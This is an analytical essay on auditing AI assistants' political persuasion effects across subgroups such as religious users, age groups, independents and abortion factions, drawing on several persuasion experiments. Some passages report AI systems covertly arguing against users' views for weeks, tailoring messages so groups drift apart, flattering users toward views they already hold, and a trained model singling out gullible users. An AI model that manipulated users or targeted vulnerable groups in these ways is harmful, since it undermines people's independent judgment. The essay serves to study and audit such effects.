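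The reward scores balance in text, so it is not a civic reward, but it has the same weakness as a party-balance rule. It measures slant along a single line between a left-leaning and a right-leaning response. A response with a tone that religious readers of both parties find condescending would still earn the full reward for balance if it fell midway between the two.

The test set places religion on the left-right scale by coding Islam as left and Christianity as right. A model that treated both faiths with equal contempt would pass that pair, even if it treated secular outlooks warmly. Two other pairs, atheism against evangelicalism and meditation against prayer, could reveal this difference in treatment, but they make up only 4% of the test, and the result would look like bias against the right. A religious person on the left would be hard to place on this scale.

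Even so, left–right training seems to have reduced other inequalities. Phan and colleagues gave the model choices between outcomes that affect different numbers of people from different groups. From these choices they calculated an exchange rate, which is the number of people in one group that the model treats as equal in value to a fixed number from a reference group. A rate of 1 means equal value. To summarise a category, they averaged the absolute values of the base-10 logarithms of its rates. An average of 0 means equality, and an average of 1 means that the model's choices typically give one group ten times the value of another. The last column converts these averages back into multiples.

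| Category | Reference group | Before training | After training | Typical factor, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 1.58 | 0.52 | 38 → 3.3 |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 1.45 | 0.68 | 28 → 4.8 |
| Religion | Atheists | 0.42 | 0.29 | 2.6 → 1.9 |
| Public figures | The model itself | 1.55 | 1.18 | 35 → 15 |

All four categories improved, which is the best evidence so far that balancing left and right can also reduce bias between groups that the reward doesn't cover. The distance from equality shrank by 67% for race and by 31% for religion, which had started much closer to equality. But the researchers tested one small model and compared it only with itself before training, so some of the improvement might have come from any training that encouraged measured answers. American disputes between left and right are also often about race and religion, so the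 benefit may not extend to a trait such as age. Most importantly, the researchers measured only the model's choices, and a model that values Christian and atheist lives equally could still persuade one group and annoy the other.

### Tests with more than two parties

A test that compares several parties covers more people than one that compares only left and right. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested three models on the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands, with seven German and eight Dutch parties. They took statements of party positions from the official websites that help voters choose a party. The models were given a passage of evidence and had to explain where a party stood on an issue. In some versions, the researchers removed the evidence, made it vague or added a passage that contradicted it. Three other models graded the explanations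 for accuracy, neutral tone and suitable confidence.

When given clear evidence, the models treated the German parties almost equally, with scores between 94% and 99%. The gaps were larger when the evidence was poor. With no evidence at all, Qwen3.6 Flash scored 28 percentage points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the others, because it tended to fill in that party's position from memory. The models also toned down political language, especially that of Die Linke and the far-right AfD. GPT-5.4 toned it down less when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", which suggests that it was responding partly to the name.

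A test that uses only clear evidence would have missed most of these gaps, and an audit of users could be too easy to pass for the same reason. The test still compares parties, however, and it omits small parties and includes no voters. Adding parties also helps less than one might expect. Suppose a developer required equal movement for supporters of all seven German parties. If each party's supporters were then divided into religious and secular groups, the rule would impose six equations on 14 movements, so eight could still vary freely.

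### The federal rule on ideological neutrality

The American government also defines balance in terms of text. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality work as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Hewitt and colleagues mention, was issued in July 2025 and requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's responses unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

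A company could comply with the order without ever surveying users, because the order sets no limit on how far their attitudes may move and names no groups of users to compare. The order also forbids only judgments put into a model "intentionally." In the earlier example, the assistant moves young users' attitudes three times as far as older users' because the young are easier to move. Nobody put a judgment about age into the model, so the order would not forbid the result.

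### DeliberationBench and the spread of opinion

DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, measures people's attitudes directly, using conversations about travel as a control. Its 4,088 American participants discussed 65 proposals with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023 and covered taxes, benefits, climate, voting and the design of chatbots. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. Conversations about policy typically lasted ten minutes, and 44% of the people who had one said it had changed their views.

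For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after talking to a model with the average change in the original poll. The two changes tended to go in the same direction. If there were no relationship, one this strong would arise by chance 2% of the time for the questions on American policy (p = 0.02) and 1% of the time for the questions about chatbots. The group that talked about travel showed no such relationship. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

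Hewitt and colleagues then repeated the comparison within subgroups, and the relationship held for groups defined by party and by initial attitude. On American policy they could check only party, because the original polls' results for other traits are unpublished. Even a check covering more traits could miss a division within a group, since opposite movements cancel out in the group's average.

They also measured polarization in two ways, with different results. The gap between the party averages barely changed (+0.03 on the scale from 0 to 10, p = 0.71). But the standard deviation, which measures the spread of all the answers, rose by 0.11 on the American policy questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls.

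Both results can be true at once, because the party gap captures only part of the spread. Statisticians usually work with the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, because it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance within parties + variance between parties.

The variance within parties is the average of each party's variance, weighted by party size. The variance between parties depends only on the two party averages. If the parties are equally large and their averages are g points apart, each average lies g/2 from the overall average, so the variance between parties is g²/4. The variance within parties cannot be inferred from a change in g.

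To see the sizes involved, suppose that everyone belongs to one of the two parties and that both the standard deviation and the party gap start at 3 points. These starting values are invented, but the changes are the ones observed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| Total variance | 9.00 | 9.67 |
| Party gap | 3.00 | 3.03 |
| Variance between parties | 2.25 | 2.30 |
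| Variance within parties | 6.75 | 7.38 |

About 93% of the increase in variance lies within the parties. The starting values hardly affect this conclusion. Even if the party gap had started as wide as the standard deviation allows, a rise of 0.11 in the standard deviation and 0.03 in the gap would put only about a seventh of the increase in variance between the parties. So people's answers moved apart mostly for reasons other than party.

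Whether the models caused the increase in spread is much less clear. The increase did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may give users the answers they want to hear, which would push people further in the direction they already lean, but they did not test this or report which people moved apart.

A developer might try to close the gap in party balance by monitoring the overall spread as well. This would be a weak alarm, because the spread depends on where people started:

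variance after = variance before + variance of the movements + 2 × covariance of starting position and movement.

The covariance is positive when people who started high tend to move up, and negative when they tend to move down. Take the earlier example about public money for religious schools, in which an assistant moved religious users up by 5 points and secular users down by 4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100, while both party averages stayed still. The variance of those movements is 22.5. If the standard deviation starts at 30 points, the result depends on how support for the schools was distributed beforehand:

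| Starting difference between religious and secular users | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|
| Religious users 20 points higher | 31.8 |
| None | 30.4 |
| Religious users 20 points lower | 28.9 |

In every row, the assistant pushes the two groups about 9 points in opposite directions. When religious users start higher, the spread grows noticeably. When the groups start level, it grows by 0.4 points, which is smaller than the change in DeliberationBench once both are on the same scale. In the last row the spread shrinks, and a developer who watched only the party gap and the overall spread would conclude that the assistant had brought people together. The developer has to compare religious and secular users directly to find the difference between them.

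### The subgroups in the feed experiment

Piccardi and colleagues compared several kinds of people in an experiment that reordered feeds on X. Participants read their own feeds for a week, so the experiment measured attitudes in something close to ordinary use. All 1,256 participants were Democrats (66%) or Republicans (34%). A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and the researchers moved posts that showed at least four. Moving these posts down made participants 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and adding more of them near the top made participants 2.5 degrees colder.

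The researchers tested whether these effects varied with traits they had chosen in advance. After they corrected for the number of tests, no trait made a significant difference. They concluded that the method does not disproportionately affect any political leaning or demographic group.

Such a conclusion can cover only the traits the researchers recorded. The public data for the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), include basic traits such as party, gender and race, as well as social standing and how strong and important each person's party identity was. The researchers also used age in the subgroup analysis, but they removed it from the public files because the data archive limits how many demographic traits a release may contain. This limit protects participants' privacy, but it also prevents outsiders from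 repeating the analysis by age. Like the participant tables, the files contain nothing about religion, and no question identifies people by their position on guns or abortion.

People who first called themselves independents appear in the data as weak Democrats or weak Republicans, as do partisans who said their attachment was not very strong. The data therefore cannot show whether independents reacted differently. The researchers also tested one trait at a time, so they did not check intersections such as young Republicans.

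The larger difficulty is precision. Pushing hostile posts down had an effect of 2.1 degrees, plus or minus about 2 degrees. A difference between two subgroups is harder to measure than an effect on everyone, because each subgroup has fewer people and the errors in both estimates add to the uncertainty. With two-thirds of the sample in one party, the margin of error for the difference between Democrats and Republicans is roughly 4 degrees. If hostile posts affected one party twice as much as the other, an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect the difference. The final version reports "no detectable differences across party lines", which is more careful wording than the conclusion about demographic groups. If the researchers had asked about religion, the margin for comparing religious and secular participants would have been about as wide.

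## Whether persuasion moves some groups more than others

A developer could argue that these blind spots do little harm because most people respond to the same message in about the same way. If an assistant moves every user by 3 points, then Democrats, Republicans, religious people and the young all move by 3 points on average, and there are no gaps between groups for a party-only rule to miss. A rule requiring zero net movement would then fully protect every group, because equal movements average zero only if nobody moves. Most of the hidden gaps in the earlier examples arose because groups responded differently, and experiments can show how common that is.

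### The case for parallel persuasion

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people respond to political information in similar ways. Drawing on a series of randomised experiments, he concludes that people on both sides of an issue usually move a little toward the position a message supports, and by roughly the same amount. The two sides therefore disagree about as much afterwards as they did before. These findings contradict the common assumption that partisans resist information they dislike. Coppock also concludes that backfire, in which such information makes people more convinced of their original view, is rare to nonexistent.

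*The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading an opinion piece moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments and found small effects whatever the context, message, sender or audience. The average advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

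This evidence makes large hidden gaps less likely, but both sets of experiments compared audiences mainly by party. If Democrats and Republicans respond alike, a party-balance rule is easy to satisfy, but religious and secular people might still respond differently. The experiments also showed the same text or video to many people, whereas an assistant writes a new reply for each user.

"Roughly the same amount" is also compatible with differences between groups that grow with the size of the effect. Suppose one of two equally large groups moves twice as far as the other. If the average movement is 0.03 standard deviations, the gap between them is 0.02, which hardly matters. If the average is 0.36, the gap is 0.24.

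### Issue factions in an eight-week experiment

Those two averages are close to real ones. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale.

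The researchers had planned in advance to estimate the covert effect in 17 subgroups. It was larger among the heaviest users of the platform and among people who had made moderate use of AI before the study, but they could not distinguish most of the subgroup differences from chance. After seeing the data, they also split participants by their original view of UBI:

| Movement toward the side the chatbot argued, in standard deviations | UBI supporters, who heard arguments against it | UBI opponents, who heard arguments for it |
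|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.022 | 0.057 |

After the open conversation, supporters had moved almost twice as far as opponents, a difference of 0.20. The margin of error for this difference is roughly 0.11, assuming that precision depends only on group size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under covert persuasion, opponents moved further than supporters by 0.035, but the margin of error is about 0.08, so this difference may be noise.

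How the chatbot delivered its arguments may also explain the reversal. Arguments for UBI fitted more easily into everyday conversation, so people the chatbot was steering toward UBI had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people it was steering away. The covert arguments against UBI also often began by acknowledging its benefits.

These results don't show which faction is easier to persuade, because supporters and opponents heard different arguments, and the case against UBI may have been stronger. An auditor would not need to know why the factions moved by different amounts, only that they did.

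Party averages could hide such a difference. Suppose an assistant openly argued against every user's view of UBI, with the effects in the first row of the table. Supporters would move 0.42 standard deviations against the policy, and opponents would move 0.22 in its favour. In a party where 34% of users supported UBI and 66% opposed it, these shifts would cancel out. If both parties had this mix, the assistant would satisfy every version of the party-balance rule. If more Democrats than Republicans support UBI, as seems likely, the party averages would reveal part of the effect.

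Groups' opinions might also move differently because they talk to an assistant about different things. On the experimental platform, 1.8% of conversations touched on economic problems but only 0.04% on abortion, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered UBI. However, Velez and colleagues found no sign that more exposure moved opinions further. They used earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The range was narrow, from about 0.8 conversations to 1.9, so heavier exposure could still matter.

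### "No difference detected" and "no difference"

Like the feed experiment, the eight-week experiment was too small to rule out some differences it did not detect. People who trusted the platform moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for people who did not trust it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

That p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 around a difference of 0.04. The trusting participants may have moved slightly less than the others or as much as 0.13 more, almost four times the average effect. The result therefore doesn't show that trust makes no difference.

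Another experiment, in Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, produced an informative null result and several uninformative ones. In it, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, random assignment determined whether they first talked to a model for three minutes, and which kind of model. Some models were told to argue for one side. Others had leaned left or right on the topic in earlier tests but were told only to stay on the subject.

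The models that merely stayed on the subject had no detectable effect on which side people ended up on. The odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. Before the study, the researchers had set a ratio of about 1.56 as the smallest effect worth caring about. The whole interval lies well below that, which is evidence that any effect toward the models' side was small. Instructing a model to argue for a side increased its effect by 10.6 percentage points.

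The comparisons between participants do not support such a firm conclusion. The researchers named six characteristics in advance that might change how far people's views moved. Five concerned the participants themselves: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, political interest and the range of news they followed. None of these five made a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

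These estimates were imprecise, however. In the conversations where models argued for a side, the estimate for belief in neutrality had a margin of error of roughly a quarter per standard deviation of that belief. People who consider models neutral could therefore be noticeably easier or harder to persuade, and the experiment could have missed it.

The sixth characteristic was whether the model argued against the participant's party, and this result did survive the correction. The odds ratio for moving toward the model's side was about half as large in such cases (a factor of 0.51, interval 0.31 to 0.83). Aldahoul and colleagues treat the finding cautiously because they had predicted no difference, their pilot study had pointed the other way, and the result was not significant when they analyzed the instructed and uninstructed models separately.

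If the finding holds up, it is an exception to parallel persuasion, but a party-balance rule could detect its effects. An assistant that argued for the same conservative policy with everyone would move Republicans further than Democrats, and comparing party averages would show the difference.

The study tested six characteristics in three sets of conversations, for a total of 18 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance alone. The study's correction for multiple tests makes such false alarms less likely but also makes real differences harder to find. That trade-off is sensible for researchers who want to establish a general fact about persuasion, but an auditor looking for people whom an assistant affects badly has more reason to fear missing them.

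### Differences by gender and by candidate

In a larger experiment, Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues had AI callers discuss defence spending or aid to the poor with about 4,300 American adults. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men, a difference between groups not defined by party. Participants also shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor. Whether the caller sounded male or female made no meaningful difference overall.

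The researchers could randomise the caller's voice and the topic but not the listener's gender. The women in the sample may have differed from the men in other ways, such as how strongly they held their views on defence, so the result does not show that gender itself makes people easier to persuade. The cause matters less for an audit, because a party-balance rule could miss the difference whatever its cause.

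An assistant's voice may also affect how persuasive it is. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary by the researchers' laboratory, reports that female voices were somewhat less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), describes this effect as small and says it comes from an exploratory analysis that needs further testing.

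Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model adapted its arguments to each person's stated political preferences, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters.

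As with UBI, the two groups heard different arguments, so the difference could come from the voters, the candidates or the quality of the model's case. Because the groups are nearly the same as the parties, a party-balance rule would detect most of this difference.

### Religion and age

These experiments leave the religious divide in the opening example largely untested. Aldahoul and colleagues examined six characteristics, which did not include religion or age. They adjusted their estimates for age, but that accounts for differences in which side older and younger people favour, not for differences in how far a conversation moves them. Velez and colleagues list their participants' age, gender, race, education, income, party and ideology, but not their religion.

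The data from the eight-week experiment could at least support a rough comparison by age. About 17% of those who completed the final survey were under 30, and 22% were 65 or older. If precision again depends only on group size, the margin of error for the difference between these groups after the open conversation would be about 0.17 standard deviations. The average effect was 0.36, so the comparison would usually detect a difference if one group had moved twice as far as the other, but it would probably miss a difference of a third. For the covert arguments, the margin would be more than three times the average effect.

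### How personalisation can separate groups

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven AI persuasion studies, whose results varied widely. Most of the variation came from the choice of model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. Differences between whole studies cannot show whether groups within each study moved apart. Still, the pattern broadly fits Coppock's thesis, because it suggests that the message matters a great deal. It also suggests that a personalised assistant could create gaps between groups by giving them different messages.

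Suppose persuasion is perfectly parallel, so everyone moves 5 points toward whatever position the assistant argues for. The assistant argues for public funding of religious schools when it talks to religious users, and against it when it talks to secular users. If half of each party is religious, the average change in each party is 0, even though religious users have moved 5 points toward supporting the funding and secular users 5 points toward opposing it. Coppock's thesis does not rule out this result, because it concerns people who receive the same message.

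An assistant can persuade some groups more than others even if it argues for the same side with everyone. For example, a system might pick the best of 12 candidate replies, much as the one built by Hackenburg and colleagues did. The candidates might move both religious and secular users by 3 points on average, but vary more in their effect on secular users, with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1.

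If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. A system that always found the best reply for each user would move religious users by 4.6 points and secular users by 6.3. This gap comes from choosing the best replies, so an experiment that tested typical replies would find no difference between the groups. Real systems predict imperfectly, so their gap would be smaller.

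An assistant needs information about its users to give different groups different messages. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT infers demographic information and retains users' opinions through its memory and custom instructions. Models can also respond to traits other than party. Researchers who studied models during the 2024 election found that answers tended to change when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", though the extent varied by model (Fortune, 2025).

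### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, measured personalisation in people's own accounts. In the last days of the campaign, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked it about the midterm elections. Each person sent every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

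ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers asked each question twice under each setting. They compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers without memory. Memory increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, it moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

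The shift came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In one of the more extreme cases, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to support for the Senate. The answer without memory scored 0, while the one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

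The audit measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether it changed anyone's attitudes. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues suggests that such a small average shift would have little effect in a single conversation, since even models selected for their political leanings did not detectably move people unless they were told to argue. That would change with a civic reward, which would train the assistant to move people. The audit's results are also preliminary, and its rating scale has the same limit as the left–right tests of text, since it runs only between the two parties.

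### Small gains from tailoring

Two studies give some reason to expect that personalisation makes only a modest difference to how persuasive a message is. The published version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that extra training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while personalisation had a smaller effect. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked GPT-4 to write political messages for particular kinds of people and found that, overall, these were not significantly more persuasive than its untargeted messages.

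The most favourable evidence for tailoring messages to individuals depends on the issue. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used tests of real advertisements to predict which one would work best on each person. When all the advertisements promoted the same policy, this targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives they tried. The advantage appeared mainly for an immigration policy. Velez and colleagues point out that for universal basic income, randomly chosen messages also changed people's opinions.

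Tappin and colleagues also found no further gain from tailoring messages to more than one trait. This is weak evidence that a single omitted attribute may matter more in practice than a complicated intersection of attributes. The evidence is weak because they looked for more persuasion overall, not the largest gap between groups.

A small average gain does not guarantee a small gap. Suppose that a standard message moves everyone equally, and that tailoring makes the assistant more persuasive with one group without making it less persuasive with anyone else. The largest possible gap is then

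largest gap = average gain from tailoring / the group's share of users.

The gap reaches this limit when the group receives the whole benefit. For an average gain of 0.2 points, the limits are:

| Group's share of users | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 1 point |
| 5% | 4 points |

Evidence that tailoring messages adds little on average is much more reassuring about large groups, such as women or the over-50s, than about a small religious minority, because a gap of several points in such a small group would barely change the overall average.

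## Choosing which groups to audit

An overall average can hide a gap of several points in a small group, so an auditor has to compare groups directly, and someone must first choose which ones. A developer could sort users in a practically unlimited number of ways, such as by religion, age, trade or favourite sport. A defensible list therefore needs criteria, ideally ones the developer wrote down before seeing any results.

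### Five criteria

The first criterion is that the group divides opinion within the parties. The auditor wants to know whether people change their views by different amounts, but experiments have rarely measured this by religion or age. Surveys routinely measure disagreement, which can serve as a proxy because people who start from different views tend to interpret the same argument differently.

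The group must also be large enough to measure, and even large surveys can include few members of a narrow group. Pew Research Center's *The political typology illustrates gaps in political values* (2026) draws on 10,357 American adults, but only 124 were Black Republicans or Black independents who lean Republican, which gave that group a margin of error of 11.4 percentage points. An audit's margins are wider still because it splits each group again, into people who talked to the assistant and people who did not.

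Third, a group's members should be able to object to being shifted. If an assistant shifted Catholics by 5 points and left everyone else where they were, people would understand why Catholics complained, whether or not they agreed. Few people would complain on behalf of left-handed people. This criterion favours groups that people recognise and care about belonging to, including some that are too small to affect any average.

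The last two criteria are practical. The auditor must be able to record the trait lawfully, and a trait deserves more attention if the model could infer it from conversation. A model that can tell who is religious can learn to treat religious users differently, much as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out gullible users. But an assistant can also treat groups differently without recognising them, if its usual style happens to suit one group better. Groups the model cannot recognise should therefore have lower priority but stay on the list.

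### Religiosity

Both parties include many highly religious people and many who are not. Pew Research Center's *Religiousness varies a lot by race among Democrats, relatively little among Republicans* measures religiosity with four questions, about prayer, belief in God, the importance of religion and attendance at services. Each answer scores 0, 1 or 2, and a total of 7 or 8 counts as highly religious. By this measure, 40% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats are highly religious, including independents who lean toward each party. Because religiosity is only weakly sorted by party, party balance does little to limit the gap between highly religious and other users. With parties of equal size, the formula given earlier shows that this gap can still reach 1.4 times the largest movement.

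An audit that compared religious with secular Democrats without recording race could easily mistake an effect of race for an effect of religion. Among Democrats, 45% of Black adults are highly religious, compared with 13% of White adults. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Religion, partisanship and ideology*, found that 77% of highly religious White Americans are Republicans or lean that way, while 68% of the least religious lean Democratic. Among Black Americans, about three-quarters of both the most and the least religious side with the Democrats.

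There is some reason to expect religious people to respond differently to an AI in particular, though not in a predictable direction. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a study of Polish students in which strong believers seemed more prone to fear AI, and other work in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations.

### Age

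Whether age divides a party depends heavily on the issue. In a May 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative*, 28% of Republicans under 30 viewed the Israeli government favourably, compared with 75% of those aged 65 and over. This 47-point gap was larger than the 35-point gap between the parties (51% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats). Among Democrats, the same two age groups differed by only 9 points.

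Age hardly divides Republicans on abortion. PRRI's *Mapping Abortion Views Across the 50 States* (2026), based on interviews with more than 22,000 adults, reports that about a third of Republican men and women under 30 want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, compared with 38% of all Republicans. Young Republicans are, if anything, slightly more conservative on the issue. An auditor who looked only at abortion would leave age off the list and miss the deepest split among Republicans over Israel.

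Age is cheap to record and meets the other criteria comfortably, so it belongs on the list whatever the issue.

### Independents

Independents can make up nearly half the country or less than a tenth of it, depending on whether people who lean toward a party count as partisans. According to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, 45% of adults called themselves independent in 2025. When interviewers asked which party they leaned toward, 20% of all adults chose the Democrats, 15% the Republicans and 10% neither. Smith and colleagues, who also counted leaners as partisans, classified 8% as independent.

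An audit that treated all independents as one group could miss opposite shifts that cancel out. If an assistant moved Democratic leaners 3 points to the left and Republican leaners 4 points to the right, the average shift among independents would be zero (0.20 × 3 = 0.15 × 4). Using five categories avoids this: Democrats, Democratic leaners, people who lean neither way, Republican leaners and Republicans. Reporting leaners separately also matters because independents are disproportionately young. Gallup found that 56% of Generation Z adults identify as independent, so a rule that covers only declared partisans leaves out most of that generation's adults.

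People who lean neither way are the hardest of the five groups to protect because they are few, no organisation represents them, and a model would have trouble identifying them from what they write.

### Abortion as a worked example

*Public Opinion on Abortion* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 36% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats, again counting leaners, want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. The 48-point gap shows that party is closely tied to views on abortion, but more than a third of Republicans disagree with most of their party. Among moderate and liberal Republicans, 53% favour legal abortion and 47% oppose it.

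Religion divides Republicans further. Pew Research Center's *A closer look at Republicans who favor legal abortion* (2022) describes who is on each side. Of the Republicans who opposed legal abortion, 39% were highly religious, compared with 6% of those who supported it. An auditor needs the percentages the other way round, which takes a short calculation. At the time, 61% of adults favoured legal abortion and 37% opposed it, and Republicans made up 26% of the first group and 69% of the second. As shares of all adults, this gives:

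| | Oppose legal abortion | Favour legal abortion | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly religious Republicans | 10.0% | 1.0% | 91% |
| Other Republicans | 15.6% | 14.9% | 51% |

About nine in ten highly religious Republicans opposed legal abortion, while the rest of the party was evenly split. That 40-point gap is nearly as large as the gap between the parties.

Religion matters less on the Democratic side. In 2022, 95% of secular Democrats and more than 80% of religious Democrats would allow an abortion for a woman who wants no more children, according to a study reported in The Christian Post's *Religious Democrats align more with secular Democrats than religious Republicans on abortion*.

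Gender is a smaller divide, and the surveys disagree about its size. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Republican men and 58% of Republican women opposed legal abortion, a gap it describes as new. PRRI found that 40% of Republican women and 37% of Republican men supported legal abortion, a gap of only 3 points.

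No trait separates people on this issue as well as their answer to the abortion question itself, which is the case for auditing issue factions directly. Suppose an assistant hardens everyone's existing view, by different amounts:

| | Share of party | Movement toward legal abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Republican opponents | 63% | −4 |
| Republican supporters | 36% | +7 |
| Democratic opponents | 15% | −5.6 |
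| Democratic supporters | 84% | +1 |

Both party averages are zero. If the parties are equally large, opponents of legal abortion across both parties have moved 4.3 points further against it and supporters 2.8 points further in favour, so the assistant has moved the two groups about 7 points further apart.

Sorting people by a single survey question also makes the factions look more distinct than they are. Hartig and colleagues asked how well two statements described people's views on abortion, one that the decision belongs solely to the pregnant woman and one that an embryo is a person with rights. A third of adults said both described their views at least somewhat well. Which faction these people fall into depends on the question's wording, so the auditor should keep the finer answers ("legal in most cases" as well as "legal in all cases") and check whether the result changes with how the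 answers are split into factions.

### People who care about an issue

Two people can give the same answer on abortion even if one thinks about it every week and the other has never thought about it before. The political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to this difference in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He found that most Americans' opinions did not form a consistent ideology, and that many people's answers changed almost as if at random when they were interviewed repeatedly. He concluded that the public divides into "issue publics", groups that each care about particular issues and have real opinions on them.

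In *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), Jon Krosnick argued that people attach great personal importance to only a few issues, those that touch their own interests, the groups they identify with or their basic values. They hold their opinions on these issues more firmly and give them more weight when they vote.

The same average shift in an audit can therefore matter very differently depending on who moved. In Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans*, 22% of adults called the conflict between Israel and Hamas very important to them personally. If an assistant moved those people by 5 points and nobody else, the average shift would be only 1.1 points, though the effect on votes could be large. An assistant is more likely to move people who care less about the issue, since firm opinions resist change. An average shift of 3 points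 might then come mostly from people who had no settled view and may soon drift back.

Groups within a party also differ in how important they consider an issue. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to call the conflict at least somewhat important. But among Republicans, 69% of those aged 50 and over said so, compared with 43% of younger ones. Among Jewish Americans of any party, the figure was 91%. Asking one extra question per issue ("How important is this to you personally?") is enough to split each faction into people who care and people who don't.

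### Attitude-based typologies

An auditor could use an existing grouping of the electorate instead of working issue by issue. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorts Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about politics and values, without using party. The groups range from 7% of adults (Leftward Progressives) to 18% (Order and Opportunity Left).

The groups show how much disagreement each party contains. Faith First Conservatives make up 25% of Republicans and the Unconventional Right 19%, but 83% of Faith First Conservatives want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases, compared with 43% of the Unconventional Right. The Order and Opportunity Left is the largest group among Democrats, at 24%, and 74% of its members call secure borders extremely or very important, compared with 20% of Leftward Progressives. About 15% of each party's supporters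 hold values that place them in groups on the other side of the centre.

Pew's groups have serious weaknesses as audit groups. Hardly anyone thinks of themselves as a member of the Order and Opportunity Left, so nobody would complain on its behalf. To be placed in a group, a user must answer 30 questions before talking to the assistant, since the conversation may change the answers. The groups also change between editions, so a developer could not compare this year's audit with one based on the next edition. In PBS's *Survey reveals political and cultural factions shaping the midterms*, Kiley explains that Pew names the groups anew each time and that other groups have absorbed the previous edition's "populist right". Straight Arrow's *Not red or blue* adds that academics consider the boundaries fuzzy.

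Age and race provide part of the same information. Pew Research Center found that 26% of Democrats under 30 are Leftward Progressives, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Half of White Democrats fall into one of the two most liberal groups, compared with 12% of Black Democrats. Auditing by age and race within each party therefore covers some of these divisions with two questions instead of 30.

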